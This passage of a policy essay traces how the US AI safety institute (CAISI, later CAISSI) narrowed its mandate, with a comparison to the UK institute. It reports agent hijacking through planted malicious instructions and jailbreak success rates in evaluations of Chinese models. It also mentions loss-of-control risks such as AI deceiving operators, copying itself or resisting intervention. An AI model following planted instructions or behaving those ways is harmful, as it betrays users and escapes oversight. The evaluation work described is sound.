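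Those people stood to lose more from the changes to NIST's general guidance than from anything that happened to the institute. A woman who suspected hiring software had rejected her unfairly could point to official advice that employers should check such software for unequal results. The advice was not law, but it came from a respected measurement agency and made it harder for an employer to claim that nobody could have expected such a check. If NIST removed the advice, she would have to rely on state laws, where they existed, or on the employer's own rules.

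## Has the narrower mandate held since then?

The narrower mandate has mostly held. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published at least five evaluations of Chinese AI models, which dealt largely with ability, cost and security. The main exception was a test of whether the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's version of events. CAISI reported this test in the two evaluations from 2025 but in none of the three from 2026.

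The centre did not become more stable, however. It lost two directors between April and July 2026 and later stopped publishing its research. By November its staff were reporting informally to the White House, and its annual budget was $10 million, the same as the institute's in 2024.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, the centre compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Publishing such studies was one of the centre's tasks under the AI Action Plan.

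Most of the findings fit the narrower mandate. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted. The institute's staff had written about this problem, called hijacking, in January. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

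CAISI also measured how far the models agreed with Party narratives, roughly as follows:

1. It wrote 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, and put them to the models in English and Chinese.
2. It checked the answers against a list of misleading Party talking points.
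3. It calculated the average percentage of those talking points that a model agreed with, which it later called the "CCP alignment score".

If a question about Taiwan has four talking points attached and a model's answer supports one of them, the model scores 25 per cent on that question.

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, while the American models scored 2 to 3 per cent. NIST's summary said that DeepSeek's models echoed "four times as many" inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American ones. The difference is real, but the ratio makes it sound larger than it was. In English, V3.1's score was only about double the American figure, and even in Chinese the model did not echo most of the talking points.

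CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers, so the slant came from the models and not from a filter on the company's website. This is useful for American businesses to know, because one that downloads a Chinese model to avoid sending its data to China might still give its customers the Party's account of the Tiananmen Square protests.

Hartford replies in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese perspectives. This may explain the slant, but it doesn't help a student who believes a false answer. His stronger point is that CAISI found no evidence of malicious behaviour by the models. Being easy to hijack is a weakness, not a deliberate backdoor of the kind Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the centre to look for.

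### Content work under another name

The DeepSeek evaluation seems to measure misinformation, even though the administration had moved NIST away from that subject a few months earlier. In March 2025 NIST dropped tools for tracking misinformation from the consortium's agreement, and in July the Action Plan told NIST to remove the word "misinformation" from its risk framework. By September CAISI was counting "inaccurate and misleading" answers to "politically sensitive questions", according to the evaluation as quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

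The work had begun before the Action Plan appeared. On 10 July, Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) described a government memo about similar tests, in which the State and Commerce Departments were using a standard set of questions in English and Chinese to see how closely Chinese models followed Beijing's talking points.

The administration could defend the distinction. CAISI was examining a foreign government's propaganda and did not tell American developers what their own models should say. NIST's earlier Generative AI Profile did advise companies on misinformation.

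But somebody at CAISI still had to decide which political claims were misleading. That is easy for the killing of protesters in 1989, which is well documented, and harder for a current dispute over trade or territory. CAISI also measured political slant only by how far a model agreed with the Chinese government. It tested American models only for comparison and did not check whether they favoured Washington's claims or those of one American party, although the administration's main complaint about ideological bias had concerned American chatbots.

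A former State Department official also recalls in Just Security that the centre's staff tested DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, within a week of its release, but that the results then sat for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. If this one person's account is right, the staff had the skills to respond quickly, but a subject that suited the administration's priorities was not enough to get their work published.

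### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI repeated the narratives test once, on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using a larger question set and adding Spanish and Arabic. In the results, published in December 2025, Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Testing only in English would have missed most of the problem. Because the questions changed, these figures cannot be compared directly with the September scores, but on the new set Kimi in Chinese did about as badly as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested.

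The table shows what CAISI covered in each evaluation.

| Published | Chinese models | Main subjects | Party narratives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Ability, cost, security, adoption | Yes, in two languages |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Ability (including cyber), adoption | Yes, in four languages |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ability (including cyber), cost | No |
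| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Ability, cyber attacks, hijacking, safeguards | No |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber attacks and related safeguards | No |

The 2026 evaluations did more than promote American AI. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two. But it also found the model cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. In September, CAISI had reported that an American model cost less than DeepSeek's best, and Lutnick had declared that "American AI dominates". The new cost result was much less convenient for him. CAISI had also chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick only those on which DeepSeek did badly.

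CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was similarly mixed. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on this Chinese model, and it refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. The biology test scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, so it is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 could help somebody make a weapon.

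The centre worked with the UK institute again on Kimi K3, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, which makes it easier to attack than most real companies.

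This was the same kind of work that the US institute had done on Claude and o1 in 2024, with better tests and foreign models. The narratives test had disappeared. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, complained about this in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, pointing out that the Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The plan required CAISI to publish its findings only "as appropriate", so it may have continued the tests in private.

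The letter reverses the usual party positions. Khanna, a Democrat, wanted the centre to carry out an instruction from Trump, and he presented it as a way to fight misinformation. His supporting documents included the Generative AI Profile and Biden's AI order, two of the texts that Republicans had attacked as attempts to control speech.

The problem itself persisted. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), an independent benchmark published in July, tested 19 models on 50 factually based claims criticising the Chinese government. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of requests about harmless claims but only 18 per cent of those about China. The rate for V4 Pro, which CAISI had evaluated in the spring, was 55 percentage points lower for the claims about China. The drop was less than ten points for ten of the 19 models, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claims criticised China.

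This benchmark measures whether a model avoids criticising Beijing, while CAISI's alignment score measures whether it repeats what Beijing says. A model that refused every question about Tiananmen might do badly on the benchmark and well on CAISI's score. Both faults matter more as Chinese models spread. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, Chinese models had since February 2026 accounted for more than 30 per cent of weekly American use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The average a year earlier was 11 per cent.

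### The renamed consortium

While the centre concentrated on security, NIST gave bias a more visible place elsewhere. In May 2026 it renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) describes six task groups. One is "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations" (BENGAL), and another deals with chemical and biological security. The other four cover a draft text on testing, risk annotation, measurement methods, and documentation cards for AI systems.

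Under Biden the consortium had no separate group for bias, so it is surprising that it has one under Trump. The group's name does not specify which kind of bias it will study. It could examine whether a chatbot misunderstands speakers of African American English, whether an image generator exaggerates stereotypes, or whether a model favours one political party. The 2025 consortium agreement gave priority to "ideological bias", which makes the last possibility more likely than it would have been in 2024. But pairing bias with other "limitations" suggests an interest in ordinary technical faults too.

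NIST itself runs the consortium. NIST's deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, issued the invitation, and members sign their research agreements with NIST. The consortium's new name no longer ties it to the institute. The arrangement therefore resembles the one in 2024, when Tabassi's lab did most of the work on bias and the institute tested frontier models.

It is too early to say how much the bias group will achieve. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had never released any records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST also planned to accept qualified applicants on a first-come, first-served basis, which is simple and hard to manipulate but does not ensure that people who have studied discrimination will join.

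NIST was also expanding its own testing. According to NIST, its Technology Test and Evaluation Division launched a programme in July 2026 that lets researchers evaluate AI in a "sequestered" environment. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the programme will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If developers have not seen the data, they cannot train a model specifically for that test.

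### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had restricted access to the model in April, and federal agencies were trying to obtain it.

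CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the order's two main provisions. The first strengthens the defences of federal computer systems and critical infrastructure, partly through a Treasury clearinghouse where companies and the government can coordinate the search for software flaws. The second sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials will use classified benchmarks of hacking ability to decide which models the arrangement covers.

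The order is narrower than Lutnick's founding statement for CAISI, which named biological and chemical weapons alongside cyber attacks. It also gives the centre a smaller role than one might expect from an order on its speciality. CSIS mentions the centre only as the office that already had testing agreements with most of the major developers, and sees the order largely as extending that practice to more agencies. The classified benchmarks may also move some of the most sensitive work away from the centre, since Lutnick put it in charge of unclassified tests.

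The administration gave the White House a larger role. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, has a specific role in deciding which models the arrangement covers, which CSIS takes as a sign that political judgement may count for more than technical expertise. Some of the decisions need political judgement, because delaying a release can cost a company a great deal of money. But whether a model can break into a power station's computers is a technical question, which the centre's staff are trained to answer.

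An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for government access. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but withdrew it at the last minute after he, his advisers and technology executives raised concerns. A 30-day limit leaves little time for difficult tests, such as studies of people working in a real laboratory. But the two institutes had complained of too little time with o1 and Claude in 2024, so a reliable month would be valuable if companies chose to grant it.

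### The House bill

The strongest sign that the narrower mandate had attracted support came on 25 June 2026, when the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law. Two years earlier, Senator Cruz had turned the committee meeting on the Senate's bill into a fight over bias, climate and equity.

The House bill would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum that Congress had appropriated for 2026. Roll Call's report on the bill covers money, staff and the new name, but not bias, individual rights or privacy. This is weak evidence about the bill's full list of functions, because a short news story can leave out a lot.

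The committee put some of the old broad agenda into separate bills. One would direct NIST to support research and standards for establishing where digital content came from, which would continue the work on synthetic content. Another would have the National Science Foundation support training for people who build trustworthy AI. With separate bills, a member of Congress could vote for both the broad and narrow agendas without asking one small office to pursue them.

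Obernolte himself thought $20 million was "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

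The unanimity also depended partly on what the committee did not discuss. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to amend a different bill so that NIST could study how data centres affect nearby communities. She said the Republican majority had threatened to withdraw that bill if she offered the amendment, and she did not offer it.

The centre could still become part of a larger dispute over state AI laws. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were drafting a broader AI bill that would establish the centre and override many of those laws. People who liked the centre might well oppose the bill to keep their state's protections.

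### Two directors, and then none

The centre's leadership was unstable while it gained these supporters. In April 2026 Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became its director and lost the post four days later. Khanna writes that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. If they were right, the reason was political but unrelated to bias or misinformation.

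Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July after about three months. Khanna's letter first describes the departure as a resignation but later cites public reports that the White House ousted him. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. The Commerce Department had said in July that it might name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

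That investigation, dated 8 November, also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking about this in August, when Khanna asked Lutnick about reports that somebody had blocked the centre from publishing its assessments and that the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. The halt in publishing was more serious than the missing narratives test. Government scientists may have good reason to keep the details of a bioweapons test secret, but a general halt also hides results that would help a hospital or a bank choose a model.

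The security work continued. In late October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. The questions concern methods that can be used for good or harm, such as making a useful material or a dangerous one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and that the best reached about 67 per cent. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible dangerous use. The government had chosen chemistry as the subject, so officials were still interested in at least one of the three risks Lutnick had named.

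By then the office had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change probably came between 13 August, when Khanna was still using the old name, and 12 October, when CNA used the new one in a report from Reuters. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The new name is weak evidence about the office's duties, and CNA still described it as a unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities.

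CNA reported on a plan to move three senior officials from CAISSI to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, at about the time Burns was dismissed, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November, in which CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former officials.

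Supporters of the arrangement argued that closeness to the President could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. It needed the money, since the UK institute had about eight times its budget. Officials who decide how to respond to a dangerous model also need to hear quickly from the people who tested it.

Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press gave no example of a changed result, but outsiders could not easily assess the risk because the centre had stopped publishing. Cruz's 2024 claim that White House political officials ran the institute fits the arrangements of late 2026 much better than those of 2024. If CAISSI's staff now found that a leading American model gave real help with a chemical weapon, the White House could learn of it at once and the model's users might never hear about it.

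## Would a narrower mandate have protected the institute?

A narrower mandate probably would not have protected the institute by itself. Limiting it to weapons and cyber attacks would have left Senator Cruz and his allies with one less argument, but the advice on bias that they quoted came from elsewhere in NIST. The Trump administration also kept most of the institute's own functions, so a narrower mandate could have saved only its name, some stability and perhaps the chance of more funding.

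The UK institute began with a broader written remit, dropped bias from it in February 2025 and later received a large increase in funding. But even before it dropped bias, it had far more money than its American counterpart, which narrowed its own mandate in June 2025 and got neither more money nor more stability.

### Three explanations of the attack

The critics' motives overlapped, but each possible cause leads to different expectations about what a hostile administration would cut.

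| If the main cause was | The administration should have cut | It should have kept |
|---|---|---|
| The breadth of the mandate | Work on bias, misinformation and other social harms | Tests for weapons and cyber attacks |
| The institute's origin under Biden | Whatever Biden's order and memorandum had started, on any subject | Work that began before Biden or had Republican sponsors |
| Opposition to government testing | Agreements with developers and tests before release | Research and advice that put no pressure on companies |

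The mandate's breadth best explains which subjects lost support. In 2025 NIST dropped fairness from the consortium's agreement, and the White House told it to remove diversity and misinformation from the risk framework, while the tests for biological, chemical and cyber dangers continued. Breadth explains less well why NIST also removed "AI safety" from the consortium's agreement, since an administration that objected only to work on social harms had no need to remove it.

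Most of these cuts fell outside the institute, however, so breadth explains more about what happened to NIST than about what happened to the institute itself. Cruz also attacked the Senate bill in July 2024 for promoting work on bias, even though its drafters had already narrowed the institute's mandate by removing bias, privacy and individual rights from its functions.

The institute's origin under Biden explains its new name better than the choice of functions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the office but kept almost the same role that Biden's memorandum had given it. If its origin had been the main objection, he could have closed it, since no law protected it. Three Republican senators had also voted to repeal Biden's order while sponsoring the bill to preserve the institute.

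The risk framework grew out of a programme that began in Trump's first term, but that origin did not protect its passages on diversity. This evidence is not conclusive, because the framework itself came out while Biden was president.

Opposition to testing is the explanation that fits the record worst. The centre signed new testing agreements in 2026, and that June Trump issued an order seeking early access to powerful models. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described the office as part of the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the office more money and support, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of the Associated Press investigation. OpenAI's request does not show that it would welcome stricter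 testing, since a company may like voluntary tests partly because they make compulsory ones less likely.

A weaker version of this explanation is more convincing. The administration may have accepted tests but opposed anything that bound or embarrassed companies. The duty to report large training runs lost its basis when Trump revoked the order, and the centre stopped publishing its research in 2026. But nobody has established why the centre stopped, and its last published evaluations were of Chinese models. Few people in the administration would have objected to embarrassing Chinese companies.

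None of the three explanations accounts well for the job cuts of February 2025. The cuts threatened the institute mainly because its staff were new, and a narrower mandate would not have changed that.

### The UK institute's original remit

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the UK institute in November 2023. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control. The founding policy paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set four priorities for testing:

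- Dual-use capabilities: whether a model could help someone commit cyber crime, acquire weapons or run a large disinformation campaign.
- Societal impacts: psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination.
- Safety and security: how well a system's safeguards withstand determined users.
- Loss of control: whether a system can deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human intervention.

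On paper this was broader than the American strategic vision, which gave no concrete example of discrimination. The British paper also suggested that examiners could study social harms partly after a model's release, using incident reports and usage data, and could build on the work of outside bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. Ministers also proposed research on ways to search training data for bias.

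The remit covered a broad range of harms, but like the American mandate, it concerned the most advanced AI and left out older, simpler software.

The UK institute's tests were narrower than its remit. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) summarises the results it had published by May 2024. Those results covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, models' ability to act on their own, and attempts to get round safeguards. These subjects fit three of the four priorities, but not the fourth, societal impacts. Both institutes had therefore promised more on individual rights than they tested.

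### From "safety" to "security"

Labour won the 2024 election and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at a conference in Munich. His department said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

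Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Hogarth's account matches the published tests better than it matches the founding paper, which had listed systemic discrimination among the things to test. Kyle seems to have dropped work the institute had promised more than work it was already doing.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. Its Fairness Innovation Challenge supported ways to reduce discrimination, and its AI assurance work was meant to help the economy adopt AI responsibly. In his statement to MPs that day, which UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) repeats, he said the institute's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

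Cruz had also objected to officials deciding what counted as bias. But Kyle called bias a worthwhile subject for other people to work on, whereas the Trump administration cancelled much of NIST's work on it or redefined bias as political slant. Kyle also included the loss of human control among the risks, warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Lutnick's list four months later omitted loss of control.

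Some experts doubted that Kyle's arrangement was enough. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears of a move away from "safety" towards "national security". One critic was Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose work the government had planned to use as a basis for its tests of societal impacts. He had reason to worry about access, because the government's institute could already examine chatbots before their release through its agreements with developers, and a company that won a grant to reduce bias in hiring software would not gain that right.

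### Budget, staff and societal research after the renaming

The UK institute's new name did not immediately bring it more money. Its budget was £66 million for 2025/26, and in October 2025 its parent department planned to give it £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, enough to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). This was a small cut, and inflation would make it larger.

A year later the government changed course. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, equal to half of all the funding planned for the four years to 2030. The technology trade association techUK supported the increase, saying in *Budget Bytes* (2026) that it had asked for more funding and calling the institute one of Britain's "most credible contributions" to international work on AI.

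The staff had grown too. In February 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) had two dozen researchers, and by mid-2026 the AI Security Institute said it had more than 100 technical staff. Some of this growth probably came before the renaming, so the renaming cannot explain all of it.

The institute has continued its research on society. The table compares the societal harms in its original remit with the research areas it has described since it was renamed.

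| Harm named in 2023 | Closest later research area |
|---|---|
| Psychological effects | Societal resilience; human influence |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Human influence |
| Damage to democracy and trust | Human influence, in part |
| Privacy harms | None listed |
| Biased outputs and systemic discrimination | None listed |

Societal resilience covers the risks that arise when people use advanced AI widely. The AI Security Institute set up a team for this, citing chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm and schools where AI was undermining learning. It was also concerned that people in charge of critical infrastructure might rely on a system's mistakes. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that included research on resilience.

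The AI Security Institute also studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found that it varied with how users phrased their messages. In an earlier study, the institute found that training language models to be politically persuasive made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive but less accurate. This was effectively research on false political content, though the institute did not label it that way. The institute could therefore continue some work on everyday harms under headings such as influence and resilience, but it had no such heading for discrimination.

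### Limits of the British comparison

The UK institute never faced a new government that had campaigned against its founder's AI policy. Its remit still included bias when Labour took power in 2024, but Labour had not promised to end work on bias. The institute's survival shows that a broad remit is no great danger when the incoming party does not object to it. Labour governed throughout 2025 and remained in power after the prime minister changed in July 2026.

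The UK institute also had direct backing at the top of government. A prime minister launched it, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advised the prime minister on AI. In July 2026 it moved into a new office serving the prime minister and cabinet. This closeness could expose its findings to political pressure, a danger critics also saw in the White House's plans for the American office. But the institute continued to publish its tests in 2026, so outsiders could at least examine some of its work.

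More money made a broad mandate easier to carry out. A body with £66 million a year can study chatbots and self-harm without taking its biologists away from weapons tests. The American institute had $10 million, so every extra subject would have left noticeably less for its other work.

The two countries may not be independent cases. Kyle announced the new name a few days after Vice President Vance criticised excessive caution about AI while in Paris, and Fortune (2025) noted how much Kyle sounded like Vance. If Kyle was partly trying to please Washington, American politics helped to narrow both institutes.

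After the renamings, the British government gave its institute a budget to 2030 and later increased it, although the institute had only an interim director in mid-2026. The American centre got no such increase and could not keep a director. Both had narrowed their missions, so the difference must have other causes, most likely political backing and money.

### How other countries set the scope

The UK and US institutes belonged to what Araujo and colleagues call the "first wave", along with Japan's. All three were technical government bodies that concentrated on the safety of advanced AI. None could regulate companies, and none was responsible for everything its government did about AI. Other governments made different choices, which the study describes as they stood in 2024:

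| Jurisdiction | Scope |
|---|---|
| Japan | Surveys, testing methods and standards, with no research and development of its own |
| European Union | Regulation of the whole AI market, with a unit for AI safety and tests of general-purpose models |
| France | Testing and research, with more emphasis on innovation |
| Singapore | Research at an existing centre, which the government turned towards safety |
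| Canada | Testing, apparently much like the first wave |

The European Union's AI Office is the best example of a broad mandate with firm support. It enforces a law, the AI Act, so a new official who dislikes part of its work cannot remove that part by renaming the office or rewriting an agreement. The American institute had no such protection. European critics still complain that the law harms competitiveness, but legal protection makes such disputes harder to settle by announcement.

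In China, where the network of AI safety organisations had little government involvement, a standards group issued technical guidance that told companies to test for ethnic discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The same guidance told them to pay attention to long-term dangers such as AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves. One set of guidance can therefore cover both discrimination and catastrophe. It can also include political obedience, which is a good reason to limit what officials may call a harmful output.

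Araujo and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that staying out of regulation had spared the first institutes some political trouble. This fits Britain better than the United States, where Cruz spoke of regulation even though the institute had no power to regulate. Trump's election the next month made that misunderstanding more dangerous for the institute.

### One body or two?

One argument for separate bodies is the amount of work. Araujo and colleagues argue that AI policy is already too large for one office and will keep growing. Agencies that know a particular field, such as health care or lending, can handle AI there, while a small expert office tries to keep up with frontier models. Separation may also limit the damage from a political attack. For example, a British minister could cancel the Fairness Innovation Challenge without affecting the tests for bioweapons risks.

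But the same arrangement may leave the rights body with less political support, because a hostile government can close it without losing any work that the government values. Separation would also not have protected the rights body from the equity ban that Cruz added to the Senate bill, which covered guidance from every federal agency. The American experience suggests that separate offices inside one agency are not enough, since Cruz blamed Kelly's institute for a document from Tabassi's lab. To protect the security work this way, the government would probably have needed separate agencies with different names and spokesmen.

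Supporters of a single body can point to shared methods. An examiner looking for racial bias and one looking for dangerous chemical knowledge both need access to the model, software that can run thousands of prompts, and a way to judge how far to trust the results. Araujo and colleagues also report the view of three Ada Lovelace Institute researchers, including Birtwistle, that safety tests cover bias poorly and that testing a model in isolation reveals too little about its effects in use. A security office that leaves bias to another body has little reason to correct either fault.

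But separate bodies can share some of these things. The UK institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so a civil rights agency could use it to run its own tests. Access to unreleased models is harder to share, but a government could ask developers to give examiners from both bodies access under one agreement.

A broad institute may also have a better claim to public support. Seth Lazar, Alondra Nelson and the White House's advisory committee, NAIAC, had all wanted a broader approach to safety. A taxpayer who was denied a loan because of faulty software may fairly ask why a government safety office studies only rare disasters. Kyle, by contrast, wrote that his narrower institute matched "public expectations", but he cited no evidence.

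An institute with a narrow mandate can also earn public trust. The Associated Press compared AI testing with the government's crash tests for cars, whose results officials share with the public and use to set national standards. Many drivers trust those tests even though the testers don't address unfair car loans. Publishing its findings and keeping politicians from altering them may matter more for an AI institute than adding subjects. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the agency that she hoped non-partisan or bipartisan experts would carry out policy in the public's interest.

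The last argument for one body is that it can attract a wider coalition. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warned that too narrow a definition of AI safety could drive people away. In 2024 the Senate bill won support from both a consumer group and a military contractor. But a wider mission can also attract more opponents, and Cruz ridiculed the warnings of catastrophe and the concern about bias in the same sentence. In 2026 the House committee voted unanimously for a bill that seems to have left bias out.

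Araujo and colleagues suggest a compromise that would have been easy for the American institute to adopt. It could have published an order of priorities, with its reasons for starting with some risks and a plan for reaching the others. For example, it could have announced that its staff would first test for dangers that required secret knowledge, while the AI Innovation Lab tested the same models for bias before release. Civil rights groups would then have had a definite promise to hold NIST to. Trump would probably have renamed the office anyway, but Cruz would have found it harder to blame Kelly's staff for the lab's work.
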